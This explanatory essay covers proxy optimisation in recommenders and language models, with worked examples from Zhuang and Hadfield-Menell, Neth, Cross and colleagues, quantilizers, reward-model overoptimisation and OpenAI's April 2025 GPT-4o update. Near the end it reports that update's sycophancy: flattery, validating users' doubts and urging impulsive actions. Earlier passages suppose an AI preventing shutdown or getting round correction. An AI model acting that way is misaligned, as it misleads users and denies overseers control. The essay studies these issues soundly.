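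Commercial interests can also distort the recommendations an individual receives. *Dance to My Tune!* (Gambato and Sandrini, 2025) analyses Spotify's Discovery Mode, in which rights holders accept lower royalties in return for promotion. The lower royalties give Spotify a reason to recommend a song that is unrelated to how well the song suits the listener.

### Do people enjoy more varied listening?

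There is little direct evidence of how recommendation affects enjoyment. In 2021 a researcher working on Deezer listening histories told CNRS News that "we know nothing about listeners' expectations". The studies above mostly record what people played. Staying subscribed and finishing a song are both weak signs of enjoyment.

The limited evidence suggests that people want different amounts of variety. In Anderson and colleagues' data, a listener's GS-score in one month predicted their score a year later fairly well (a correlation of 0.56). Even people with broad tastes played more songs when Spotify ranked the songs by closeness, though they also skipped 4.7% more. Someone who plays the same album every evening may be happy, and pushing her towards jazz because varied listeners are better customers would replace one proxy with another.

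A listener might prefer a familiar song every time the app offers a choice and still wish at the end of the year that she had discovered more. A company could test this by giving some subscribers a more varied mix for several months and asking how much they enjoyed it. Anderson and colleagues warn that such experiments are difficult to design, because a "diverse" selection can be anything from well curated to completely random, and reactions to a bad mix would be poor evidence of how people would respond to a good one.

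## A recommender in a mathematical model: when does an incomplete objective do harm?

Studies of real feeds and music apps can't settle how recommenders affect enjoyment, partly because nobody can observe everything users value. A mathematical model avoids this problem because the modeller specifies what people value and how much of it the system can detect. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) use such a model in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* to work out when optimising an incomplete objective leaves people worse off than before.

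### Four attributes and one budget

The model describes the world as a list of attributes, numbers that people would like to be higher. People's *true utility* depends on every attribute. Resources are limited, so beyond some point raising one attribute means lowering another. The designers can't write down everything they care about, so they give the system a proxy that depends on only some of the attributes. The system then changes the world in small steps, indefinitely, to raise the proxy.

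One example is a recommender whose designers care about four things: ad revenue (A), the quality of engagement (B), the diversity of the content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). True utility is the sum, A + B + C + D. Users have only so much attention and a screen has only so much room, which the model expresses as

A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100

Because each attribute is squared, each extra unit of it uses more of the budget than the one before. Raising ad revenue from 1 to 2 uses 3 units of the budget, while raising it from 7 to 8 uses 15.

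Ad revenue is easy to measure. Measuring engagement quality or diversity takes effort and money, and measuring community well-being is extremely hard. The designers settle for a proxy, ad revenue plus engagement quality (A + B). They start from a chronological or random feed, where diversity and well-being are both high.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell plot how true utility rises and then falls, but they don't list the values behind the curve. The numbers below are a worked example and don't come from the paper. In this example, no attribute can fall below zero, A and B start at 1, C and D start at 5, and the recommender uses up the spare budget before it takes anything from diversity or well-being.

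| Stage | A and B (each) | C and D (each) | Proxy (A + B) | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 5 | 2 | 12 |
| Spare budget used up | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Trading C and D for A and B | 6 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.48 |
| Trading further | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Optimising the proxy at first raises true utility to 20, the highest possible in this example. Every further step raises the proxy but lowers true utility, and the loss per unit of proxy gained keeps growing. In the last step, the recommender gives up all the remaining diversity and well-being, 2 units in total, to raise the proxy by 0.14.

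Even so, the final feed is worth 14.14, more than the 12 it started with, though the designers should have stopped at 20. If C and D had started at 7, with the whole budget in use, true utility would have begun at 16. The recommender would still have passed through 20 and ended at 14.14, but the result would be a net loss. The same objective can therefore help or harm, depending on how good the feed was at the start.

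The result also depends on whose utility is counted. The designers' total includes ad revenue, which users don't enjoy. If users care only about B + C + D, their utility starts at 11 in the first example, rises to 15 when the spare budget runs out, and ends at 7.07. The recommender has then improved the feed by the designers' measure but made it much worse for users. The model leaves out this conflict because it treats all the humans as one person with one set of values.

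### Why unmentioned attributes fall to their minimum

The paper's first theorem is that if the system settles, every attribute left out of the proxy ends at its lowest possible value. Suppose the recommender has settled on a feed that still contains some diversity. Removing a little would free some of the budget, which the recommender could use to increase ad revenue. The new feed would score higher, because the proxy includes ad revenue but not diversity, so the recommender wouldn't have settled on the old one. The same reasoning applies until there is no diversity left to remove, however much people value it.

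Russell (2014), in *Of myths and moonshine*, had already made the point informally. He wrote that a system whose objective depends on only some of its variables will often set the others to extreme values, and that people may care about one of those variables. He compared this to King Midas, where "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". In the theorem, the extreme value is the minimum because the neglected attribute uses resources that could go towards the objective instead.

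That reason doesn't always apply. A music recommender optimised for revenue over several years would keep some variety if varied listening kept people subscribed. The theorem also describes only the end point of optimisation, and real systems may be far from it. YouTube Music's recommender, for example, could still increase plays of unfamiliar music without a measurable loss of engagement.

### How bad the result can be

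Losing an attribute entirely may not be a disaster, as the final value of 14.14 shows. The second theorem states when it must be. It concerns the set of all states that the available resources allow and that provide at least a chosen level of utility, however low. A set is *compact* here if it includes its own boundary and doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction. If the set is compact for every level, maximising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes true utility down to the chosen level or below, provided that some unmentioned attribute can fall far enough. If the set is not compact for some level, a system can maximise at least one incomplete proxy without this happening.

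Loosely, compactness means that a big enough change in any direction makes the world either impossible or undesirable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that it follows, under some technical conditions, from diminishing returns. They define an attribute's *sensitivity* as

sensitivity = extra utility from a little more of the attribute ÷ extra budget it uses

In the recommender, an attribute at level s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s). At the start of the first example, ad revenue has a sensitivity of 0.5 and diversity 0.1, so a unit of budget does five times as much good if it goes to revenue. By the time revenue has reached 7 and diversity is at 1, revenue's sensitivity is 0.07 and diversity's is 0.5, but the recommender is still moving budget to revenue.

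The paper presents the recommender as a case of the second theorem, but it doesn't quite fit. The theorem assumes that lowering an attribute always frees some budget. Here the budget counts squared values, so this is true only above zero, and an attribute at −5 uses as much budget as one at 5. The recommender therefore gains nothing by pushing diversity below zero, and true utility ends at 14.14 however low diversity could go.

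The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives a toy example that fits better. It has two attributes, such as happiness (x) and beauty (y). True utility is x + y, and the constraint is

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

True utility is highest, at about 6.64, when happiness and beauty are both about 3.32. A system that maximises only happiness drives beauty to its minimum. If that minimum is 0, happiness and true utility both end at about 4.25. If it is −10, happiness ends at about 4.32 and true utility at about −5.7, so the system gives up ten more units of beauty to gain 0.07 of happiness. With a lower minimum, it would give up even more beauty.

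### Neth's objections and his two conditions

Neth thinks the second theorem doesn't explain why optimising proxies goes wrong. His first objection is that it doesn't prove any harm will occur. If happiness and beauty both start at 2, and beauty can't fall below 0, maximising happiness raises true utility from 4 to 4.25, even though the compactness condition holds. (If both start at 3, true utility falls from 6 to 4.25.) The theorem shows only that the result would be terrible if beauty could fall far enough, which may not be possible.

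This limits what we can conclude from the theorem about dull feeds. A feed cannot be less varied than a single clip on repeat, and a bored user can close the app.

His second objection is that compactness excludes any utility function with a worst possible level. If utility can't go below some floor, every feasible state is at least as good as the floor. The set of feasible states isn't compact, because attributes can fall without limit while the state stays feasible. But the same failure can occur when utility has a floor. Neth squeezes x + y between 0 and 1 with an S-shaped function, which leaves the ranking of states unchanged. The best state is therefore the same, and the happiness maximiser still chooses the same inferior one, but the theorem no longer applies.

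He proposes two conditions in its place. *Minimal Balance* holds if, in every state that is truly best, at least one unmentioned attribute is above its minimum. By the first theorem, maximising the proxy drives all of them to their minimum, so it can't end in a best state. The recommender meets this condition, since its best feed has diversity and well-being at 5. But Minimal Balance shows only that the designers could have done better, and they might still have improved on the feed they began with.

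*Actual Balance* is a stronger condition. It requires that some attribute missing from the proxy starts above its minimum, and that every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the start. Maximising the proxy then ends in a net loss. In the recommender, the best feed with no diversity is worth 17.32. A feed that starts with A and B at 4 and C and D at 5 is worth 18, so Actual Balance holds and maximising A + B does harm. Harm can also occur when the condition fails. The earlier feed that started at 16 doesn't meet it, but still ended worse off because the recommender removed well-being along with diversity.

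Neth thinks Actual Balance is plausible because the world is already at least somewhat well-rounded, and there is usually some reason for the way things are. This argument seems more convincing for a school day, which teachers have adjusted over generations, than for a social feed that a company designed a few years ago.

His conditions also suit goods that are hard to measure. Actual Balance requires only judging which of two states is better, so someone can accept it without believing that enjoyment comes in units. Compactness depends on the numerical scale as well as the order, so compressing the scale was enough to violate it.

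Neth also defines two measures of the damage. *Ideal proxy loss* is the true utility of the best state minus that of the state the proxy leads to. *Actual proxy loss* uses the starting state instead of the best one. For the recommender, the ideal loss is 20 − 14.14 = 5.86. The actual loss is 1.86 for the feed that started at 16, and −2.14, a gain, for the one that started at 12. The ideal loss is what the designers would gain by finding out what users really value and aiming at that, so this is worth doing if it uses up less than 5.86 units of utility.

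All these results concern the long run, and Neth concedes that they don't show how soon the harm begins. He notes, though, that true utility rises and then falls in a similar way in experiments with reward models.

### Objectives that are almost right

An objective can also be wrong without leaving anything out. Winter Cross and three colleagues study this possibility in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, partly to formalise Yudkowsky's argument that human value is fragile. In their scenario, researchers train an agent, test whether its values are close enough to human ones, and let it optimise the world if it passes. Cross and colleagues ask how strict the test must be to exclude every disastrous set of values.

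It defines an *optimiser* by how it changes the probabilities of different states of the world. An optimiser with no power leaves the probabilities unchanged. As its power grows, the average outcome never gets worse by the agent's own standard, and in the limit almost all the probability lies on states that the agent rates at or near the top. One example is the Boltzmann optimiser. It multiplies the initial probability of each state by e^(kg), where g is the value the agent gives that state and k is the optimiser's power, and then rescales the results to add up to 1.

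Under the paper's definition, an agent's values are *catastrophic* if, whatever the initial probabilities, every optimiser that pursues them drives expected human value towards its lowest possible level as the optimiser's power grows.

The paper illustrates the idea with a railway junction. Two trains approach it, and the agent controls a switch for each. People want both trains to go straight on. Turning one causes a delay, and turning both causes a crash. The table gives the paper's values for each setting, followed by the probabilities a Boltzmann optimiser would produce if all four settings started out equally likely.

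| Setting | Human value | Agent's value | k = 0 | k = 10 | k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 | 25% | 25.9% | 0.7% |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 | 25% | 3.5% | under 0.1% |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 | 25% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 | 25% | 70.4% | 99.3% |

The agent's values match people's for three of the four settings, but it gives the highest value to the fourth, which is the worst. As a result, expected human value falls from 0.50 to 0.26 and then to about 0.01.

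Theorem 4.1 applies to a world with N possible states, each with a value between 0 and 1. An agent passes the test if it disagrees with people about no more than a fraction β of the states. If people rate no state as a perfect 1, catastrophic values can pass exactly when the test allows at least one mistake (β ≥ 1/N). Cross and colleagues prove this by copying the human values and raising only the worst state's value to 1. A junction with 20 switches has more than a million settings, so researchers would have to rule out an error rate of about one in a million.

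Theorem 4.2 gives a more hopeful result, which is that a slightly wrong objective is less dangerous when people would be happy with many of the possible states. If people rate M of the N states as perfect, and use at least three different ratings, catastrophic values can pass only when β is at least (M + 1)/N. The agent must misjudge every perfect state as well as the worst one, because otherwise an optimiser might end up in a state that people love. For example, if people would be entirely happy with 200 out of 1,000 possible feeds, the agent would have to misjudge at least 201.

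The paper also considers a world whose states vary continuously, like the positions of atoms in a box. In such a world, no test of this kind is strict enough, because a proxy can match human values closely everywhere except for a spike at the worst state, and it will still pass if the spike is thin enough.

These theorems prove that a catastrophic proxy can pass the test, but not that training is likely to produce one, as Cross and colleagues acknowledge. They built their proxies by hand, and describe the one with the spike as not particularly natural. Estimating the risk would require knowing which values training tends to produce. Training may favour simple values, but they leave that question open. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem has an advantage here because it applies to every proxy that omits an attribute, as long as the attributes compete for resources.

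### Why mentioning everything may not be enough

The most obvious repair for the recommender is to add diversity and well-being to its objective, but this works only if the designers also get the weights about right. If the objective is 10A + B + C + D, the recommender ends with ad revenue at 9.85 and the other three at 0.99 each. True utility is then 12.81, which is worse than the 14.14 reached when the objective left out diversity and well-being. With a smaller error, such as 2A + B + C + D, true utility ends at 18.90, not far below the best possible.

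Cross and colleagues also have a theorem about agents that always prefer more of everything people care about but may trade one thing for another at the wrong rates. How badly such an agent can do depends on the *Pareto frontier*, the set of states in which no attribute can rise unless another falls. If the possible states are bounded, some agent of this kind will reduce true utility to a given level or lower if and only if the frontier contains a state with true utility at or below that level. The recommender's frontier includes a feed with ad revenue at 10 and everything else at zero, which has a true utility of 10. An objective that rewards all four attributes could therefore still lead to a feed made up entirely of advertising.

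The paper's example is a restaurant agent whose objective includes both the number of meals served and customers' satisfaction, and which has accurate figures for both. It might still buy the cheapest ingredients and serve as many meals as possible to customers who hate them. The result depends on the shape of the frontier, but the agent always ends up somewhere on it, so it could not improve either quantity without reducing the other.

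*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* examines how much information designers would have to supply to make a fixed objective safe for a very capable agent. They would need to identify a safe outcome, and then many more in case the agent couldn't attain the first. For an agent that maintains a company's software, the paper's example has terabytes of information per outcome and millions or billions of outcomes. Its basic theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome reveals nothing about any other. This assumption makes the task look harder than it is, since someone who enjoys one varied playlist will probably enjoy a similar one. The paper argues that the amount of information required would remain enormous even if the agent could generalise across similar outcomes, but it considers only one simple form of generalisation.

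### Changing the objective along the way

In all these models, the harm comes from optimising a fixed objective for too long or too hard. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider having a person check the results at regular intervals and either give the system a new proxy or switch it off. In the worst case this doesn't help, because the system could destroy a great deal of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue before anyone reacted. The only guaranteed way to avoid a loss is then to switch it off immediately.

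Designers can do better if the system is *efficient*, meaning it lowers one attribute only in order to raise another that the proxy includes. They should then build the proxy from the attributes with the highest sensitivities. Near the current state, any gain in that proxy is also a gain in true utility, and the designers can update the proxy before that stops being true. In the feed that started at 16, A and B have sensitivities of 0.5, compared with 0.07 for C and D, so A + B is the right initial proxy. When all four attributes reach 5, their sensitivities are equal and the designers should stop.

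Another option is to limit the system's impact by requiring it to keep every unmentioned attribute unchanged. Any gain in the proxy is then a gain in true utility. If C and D stay at 5 in the first example, the recommender raises A and B to 5 and reaches 20, the most it can achieve. But in the second example, holding C and D at 7 leaves no spare budget, so the feed stays at 16. The restriction prevents the harm but also blocks an improvement that the designers would have wanted.

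Combining the two methods avoids this problem. At each stage the designers mention only the most and least sensitive attributes and hold the rest fixed. The recommender might start at (1, 1, 7, 7) and trade diversity for ad revenue until both are 5, which raises true utility to 18. It could then do the same with engagement quality and well-being, which raises true utility to 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under their assumptions, this procedure always leads to the best possible state.

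Neth objects that the problem arose because the designers lacked the knowledge this procedure requires. They left well-being out because they couldn't measure it. To follow the procedure, they would have to measure each attribute when its turn came, know its sensitivity, and notice if any of the others changed. He doubts that anyone who could do all this would need a proxy. He thinks using several proxies at once helps but still misses whatever nobody can measure.

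A guaranteed minimum requires less knowledge. Attributes left out of the objective fall as low as they can, so raising the lowest permitted level directly limits the loss. If diversity and well-being couldn't fall below 4, the recommender would end at 19.66 instead of 14.14. The school that guarantees a minimum break time uses the same method. Someone still has to check that the system stays at or above the minimum, which is easy for minutes of break but hard for a community's well-being.

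Neth advises designers to construct the best proxy available, optimise it for a while, and stop if things seem to be getting worse. They can then look for a better proxy and start again. He calls this "chill optimization". It requires designers to know only whether true utility is rising or falling. It wouldn't necessarily lead to the best state, or even to an improvement, but it would avoid a long decline.

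Even that can be hard to know. The effects of a change may take time to appear, and things may be getting worse for unrelated reasons, in which case stopping would be a mistake. Neth adds that an advanced AI system might prevent people from switching it off. The people in charge also have to be willing to stop, and Facebook was reluctant to make fixes to its feeds that might lower MSI.

### Optimising less

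Designers can also keep an imperfect objective and pursue it less hard. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* concludes that even a crude proxy can help. Its proof assumes that the agent is penalised for departing from some harmless default behaviour, and that some default behaviours are better than others. In practice, developers can apply such a penalty or stop training early. The theorem shows that a suitable amount of optimisation pressure exists, but designers still have to find it, and a weaker system will also miss some of the benefits of a stronger one.

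Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed a different way to limit optimisation. When MIRI announced her paper in 2015, it gave the example of a system whose only task is to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. A *quantilizer* would rank the available actions by expected profit and pick one at random from the top 1%, say, or the top 10%, rather than always taking the best.

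Random choice helps because it limits how likely any particular mistake is. If a quantilizer picks at random from the best fraction q of the actions, no action is more than 1/q times as likely as it would be if the system picked from all of them. Suppose a junction has 20 two-position switches, and the agent wrongly gives the highest value to one disastrous combination. A maximiser would choose that combination every time, while a quantilizer that picked from the best 1% would choose it about once in 10,500 times.

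The method is much less useful with only four settings, as in the paper's junction. A quantilizer that picked from the best half would cause a crash 50% of the time. Repeated use is also risky, since a railway that set its 20 switches 10,500 times would probably have an accident. Cross and colleagues nonetheless recommend research on designs like this. They think a quantilizer might also be easier to correct than a maximiser, which could try to get round any correction.

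Quantilizers protect best against disasters that are rare among the high-scoring options, and a loss of variety may not be rare. If nearly all the feeds that score well on engagement are repetitive, a feed picked at random from the best 1% will probably be repetitive too. Picking from a larger share of the feeds would make a varied one more likely, but also one that nobody wants to watch.

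## Language models trained on approval: sameness and flattery

Developers who train a chatbot to score highly with a reward model usually limit the optimisation by penalising the chatbot for moving away from its original behaviour. Training on ratings can still make its answers more alike, even if every rating is accurate. If raters are consistently biased, training can also teach the chatbot to do whatever pleases them at that moment, such as flattering them.

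### How training on ratings reduces variety

A language model gives every possible answer a probability and normally picks among them at random, so someone who asks twice for a story opening may get two different ones. Training on ratings changes those probabilities. The usual aim is to maximise

average reward − β × (distance from the original model)

The distance is the *KL divergence*, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities has moved from another. The number β sets the price of moving, so a small β means strong optimisation. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, start from a known result about the model that does best by this measure. It follows the same rule as the Boltzmann optimiser in the railway example, with 1/β as its power, so each answer's probability is proportional to

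original probability × exp(reward/β)

Take four story openings that the original model was equally likely to write, with rewards of 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7.

| Opening | Reward | Before training | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 25% | 28.9% | 64.4% | 86.5% |
| B | 0.9 | 25% | 26.1% | 23.7% | 11.7% |
| C | 0.8 | 25% | 23.6% | 8.7% | 1.6% |
| D | 0.7 | 25% | 21.4% | 3.2% | 0.2% |
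| Average reward | | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

At β = 1 the ratings barely affect which opening the model writes, but at β = 0.05 it nearly always writes A, and writes D about once in 470 attempts.

Suppose the rewards are exactly right, and readers like A a little more than B. Someone who wants one story is then slightly better off after training, but a teacher who asks for thirty openings to hand round a class would get about 26 copies of A. Varying the openings would not raise the average reward. Only the penalty preserves variety, and it preserves whatever mixture the original model had.

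Real training only approximates this ideal, but the example shows how a small gap in reward can become a large gap in probability. At β = 0.05, A is 7.4 times as likely as B because it scored 0.1 more. A gap that small may mean very little. For *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 25 human judgements on each of 750 answers and 500 pairs of answers to open-ended requests. People often disagreed about which of two answers was better. Reward models matched the average human rating less well when answers were of similar quality, and also when people disagreed. A reward model may therefore score one answer higher when people would have rated the two equally good, and training then amplifies the difference.

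### Why raters favour the familiar

Zhang and colleagues think the ratings themselves lean towards conventional text. Psychologists have long found that people tend to like what they have met before and what they can process easily. If raters do the same, their ratings contain a bonus for typical answers:

reward = true quality + α × log(original probability)

The original model learned from a huge amount of human writing, so the probability it gives an answer is a rough measure of how typical that answer is. Among answers of equal true quality, the ideal trained model then gives each one a probability proportional to its original probability raised to the power γ, where

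γ = 1 + α/β

For example, suppose people think four openings are equally good, and the original model wrote them 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the time. If α is 0.2 and β is 0.1, then γ is 3. The shares become 64%, 27%, 8% and 1%, so the rarest opening almost disappears.

*Verbalized Sampling* tests for such a bonus using 6,874 pairs of answers from a public dataset. Raters had marked the two answers in each pair as equally correct, but they tended to find the more typical one more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 using one model to judge typicality and 0.65 using another, and both results are very unlikely to be due to chance. However, the more predictable of two equally correct answers may also be clearer, in which case part of its bonus is justified.

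Sameness also has causes other than ratings. Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, measured the variety of text from OLMo-2-7B at successive stages of its training. Variety fell when developers trained the model on example answers, before they used any preferences. It fell again when they trained it on preferences between answers, and again when they rewarded it for answers that a program could check. The first of those falls is not inevitable. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), training on examples leaves some models less varied than the text they are meant to imitate and others more varied, depending on the model and the data.

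### How alike are the answers?

Jiang and colleagues filtered real conversations with a chatbot to find 26,070 requests that have many good answers, such as a request for a motto or a product description. They gave 100 of these to more than 70 models and collected 50 answers to each request from every model. They scored how similar the answers were by comparing their numerical representations, as Hosanagar and Ahn did with their students' stories. A score near 1 means two answers are almost the same.

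For the 25 models described in detail, the average similarity between one model's answers to the same request was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Average similarities between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for the motto of a social media page about success and wealth, two models from the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen family produced the same nine words. People who try several chatbots to get more varied answers may therefore get less variety than they expect.

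Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that these numbers exaggerate the problem. Jiang and colleagues had compared them with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which is only 0.1 to 0.2. But two metaphors about time will score higher than that merely because both are metaphors about time. Schaeffer and colleagues looked at pairs of answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Between 20% and 32% of those pairs scored above 0.8, depending on how the researchers sorted the ideas, compared with 61.2% of pairs in the original study, which used a setting meant to increase variety. Some sameness remains after this correction, but a good deal less than the original comparison suggested. The current version of *Artificial Hivemind* describes the unrelated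 pairs as a guide to the scale, not a matched baseline.

For their critique, Schaeffer and colleagues also tested newer models, asking 15 from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Of the 750 answers, 80.5% compared time to a river. The next most common comparison, to a sculptor, appeared in 18.4%, and some answers offered several metaphors. Among answers that settled on one, the river's share was 85.1%. It was 90.2% in the older study's data, from 43 open models, but the request was worded slightly differently, so the drop is weak evidence of progress. Time was also an unusually bad case, among the least varied of the twelve topics the researchers tried, which included love, food and the internet.

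None of this shows that models are less varied than people. Writers have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and a roomful of people might make the same comparison. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to find out by paying people online for metaphors, but discarded the replies because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

*Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?* (Thennal and Hatzel, 2026) compared human stories from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum, with stories that ten language models wrote from the forum's prompts. Human judges and three automatic methods assessed how similar the plots were, and the models' stories were consistently more alike than the human ones. The most advanced models in particular converged on a generic story that resembled individual human stories but lacked the range of the forum as a whole. The forum has many more writers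 than the ten models, but the comparison is relevant if a few models take over writing that many people used to do.

People who only borrow ideas from a model also write more similar stories. In Doshi and Hauser's online experiment (*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, 2024), some writers could get ideas for a short story from a language model and others worked alone. Readers found the stories with AI ideas more creative, better written and more enjoyable, especially when the writer was less creative, but those stories were also more alike. Hosanagar and Ahn's students likewise produced less varied work as a group.

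Doshi and Hauser's result suggests that enjoyment and variety don't always disappear together. A person who read one of the stories probably enjoyed it more because of the AI, but an editor reading two hundred submissions might enjoy them less because they are more alike. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, since each writer gains by using the AI's ideas while the range of stories narrows for everybody.

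### When sameness is what people want

Variety does not help when someone asks a chatbot a factual question, such as what the capital of Australia is. People want the right answer every time, so training that concentrates probability on that answer is working as intended. Jiang and colleagues set aside 8,817 closed requests like this before they measured anything. *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), a survey of research on variety in language models, likewise treats variety as a goal for particular tasks, such as creative writing and brainstorming.

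Even in creative work, more variety isn't always better. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that too much of it produces random, unhelpful responses. An untrained model sometimes begins a story with a shopping list. Training removes such openings, and few readers miss them. Most people who ask for a bedtime story want only one, and they lose nothing if another family hears something similar.

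This reply justifies removing bad answers and choosing one answer where only one is right, but not losing opening B in the earlier example, which readers liked nearly as much as A. Developers use one model for both kinds of request, but a value of β that suits questions about capitals may be far too small for stories.

Models can also fail to produce variety when a request explicitly calls for it. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tested requests for an even spread over several options. More than 94% of the answers were the same option. The model's bias towards it could be so strong that no randomness setting available to users would have overcome it. The paper traces the problem to the training that teaches models to follow instructions.

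### Can prompts or new training bring variety back?

Thennal and Hatzel found that stories became little more varied with a higher *temperature*, a setting that makes a model's choices more random, or with instructions about what to avoid. High temperatures also tend to produce incoherent text.

Zhang and colleagues suggest asking a model for several answers at once, with the probability of each, a method they call verbalized sampling. When they asked a model five separate times for a joke about coffee, it told the same one each time, about a coffee that reports a mugging to the police. They then used this method to ask for five jokes. A model asked for one joke tends to give its most likely one, but even its most likely list of five contains several different jokes. Asking for probabilities also pushes the model towards describing the whole range it learned before later training narrowed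 it.

They had 30 people per task rate how different pairs of results were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

| Task | Ask for one at a time | Ask for a list | Ask for a list with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |

Asking for a list produced nearly all the improvement for jokes, while adding the probabilities produced it for stories. *Verbalized Sampling* reports that, by an automatic measure, the method recovered about two thirds of the variety the model had before its later training. The simplest version of the prompt made smaller models' writing somewhat worse, as scored by a language model. Larger models' writing declined less, and some more elaborate versions improved it.

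These tests used models from 2025. Schaeffer and colleagues tried five simpler rewordings of the prompt on their newer models, such as telling the model it is a poet known for startling imagery. The answers became considerably more varied by the numerical measures of meaning. Among answers with a recognisable idea, the share with the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% under the strongest rewordings. But the effective number of ideas, which counts common ideas more heavily than rare ones, rose only from 3.34 to 3.99 at best, and this rise could have been due to chance. The proportion of answers with no recognisable idea roughly doubled, from 20% to between 39% and 45%. The researchers didn't check whether the new metaphors were any good.

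So prompts can make a model give its most common answer less often, but it is less clear that they make current models produce many new ones. They also help only if somebody uses them, though Schaeffer and colleagues point out that a company can add them without the user needing to know. Jiang and colleagues think developers should also change the training so that a model's default answers are varied.

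*Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of training data, describes several ways to preserve variety in a model's answers. Spectrum Tuning trains a model on a wide range of valid answers to the same request. With DivPO, developers keep good but rare answers when they select training examples. CRPO rewards novelty and surprise as well as usefulness. All three give variety some influence on training, the same fix that follows from the mathematical model of a recommender. As in that model, the weight given to each goal matters, because a novelty score is also a proxy, and a language model could raise it by writing nonsense. Encouragingly, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* finds that training on examples can bring variety closer to a chosen target, whether it starts too low or too high. Someone still has to choose that target, and the variety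 in people's own answers would be a natural choice if researchers could still collect them.

### When the reward itself is wrong

Variety can fall while quality rises, as happened with the teacher's thirty openings. If training against an imperfect reward model goes on long enough, quality can fall too. The classic measurement of this decline is in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), by Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI.

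Tracking real human opinion through a long optimisation would have required a huge number of ratings, so Gao and colleagues replaced the humans with a large reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). They used this "gold" model's comparisons between pairs of answers to train smaller reward models, the proxies. They then optimised language models against a proxy and tracked the gold score.

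In one method, called best-of-n, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. The gold score at first rose with n and later fell, and a simple formula fitted the curve:

gold score = d(a − bd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, and a and b depend on the proxy. If a is 1 and b is 0.2, values chosen only for illustration, the gold score peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. It falls to 1.16 for the best of 60,000. Gao and colleagues worked out their formula from experiments with up to 1,000 answers, then confirmed that it predicted the result for 60,000. Reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself to earn a higher score, produced a similar rise and fall with a slightly different formula.

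Regressional Goodhart alone would only have slowed the gold score's rise, so Gao and colleagues conclude that some other kind of error must be involved. They also found that penalising distance from the original model worked much like stopping early. It limited the damage but didn't give a better answer at any given distance. They warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Some newer methods skip the reward model and train directly on people's preferences. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that over-optimisation occurs with these methods too, and that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fits it well. This happened partly because models relied on simple features such as length, but correcting for length didn't solve the problem and may have made it worse.

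More data raises the best attainable score, but slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold score reached with each. The gain grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. In the simplest form of this law, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the best attainable gain by only about 41%. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the distance a developer allows should grow with the logarithm of the data.

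A language model stood in for the human judge in all three studies. Aouad and colleagues used one with 70 billion parameters, and the 2024 study used GPT-4. The curves therefore show what happens when a weaker judge replaces a stronger one, not how much optimisation it takes before real people like the answers less. In April 2025 OpenAI ran into the problem of over-optimisation with its own users.

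### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. ChatGPT became noticeably more flattering. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the new version also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. It calls this behaviour *sycophancy*.

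OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mixture of reward signals for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used fresher data and its memory of past conversations. Each change looked like an improvement when OpenAI tested it separately. The company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User feedback probably made the problem worse because it sometimes favours agreeable answers. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI hasn't shown how much the ratings contributed.

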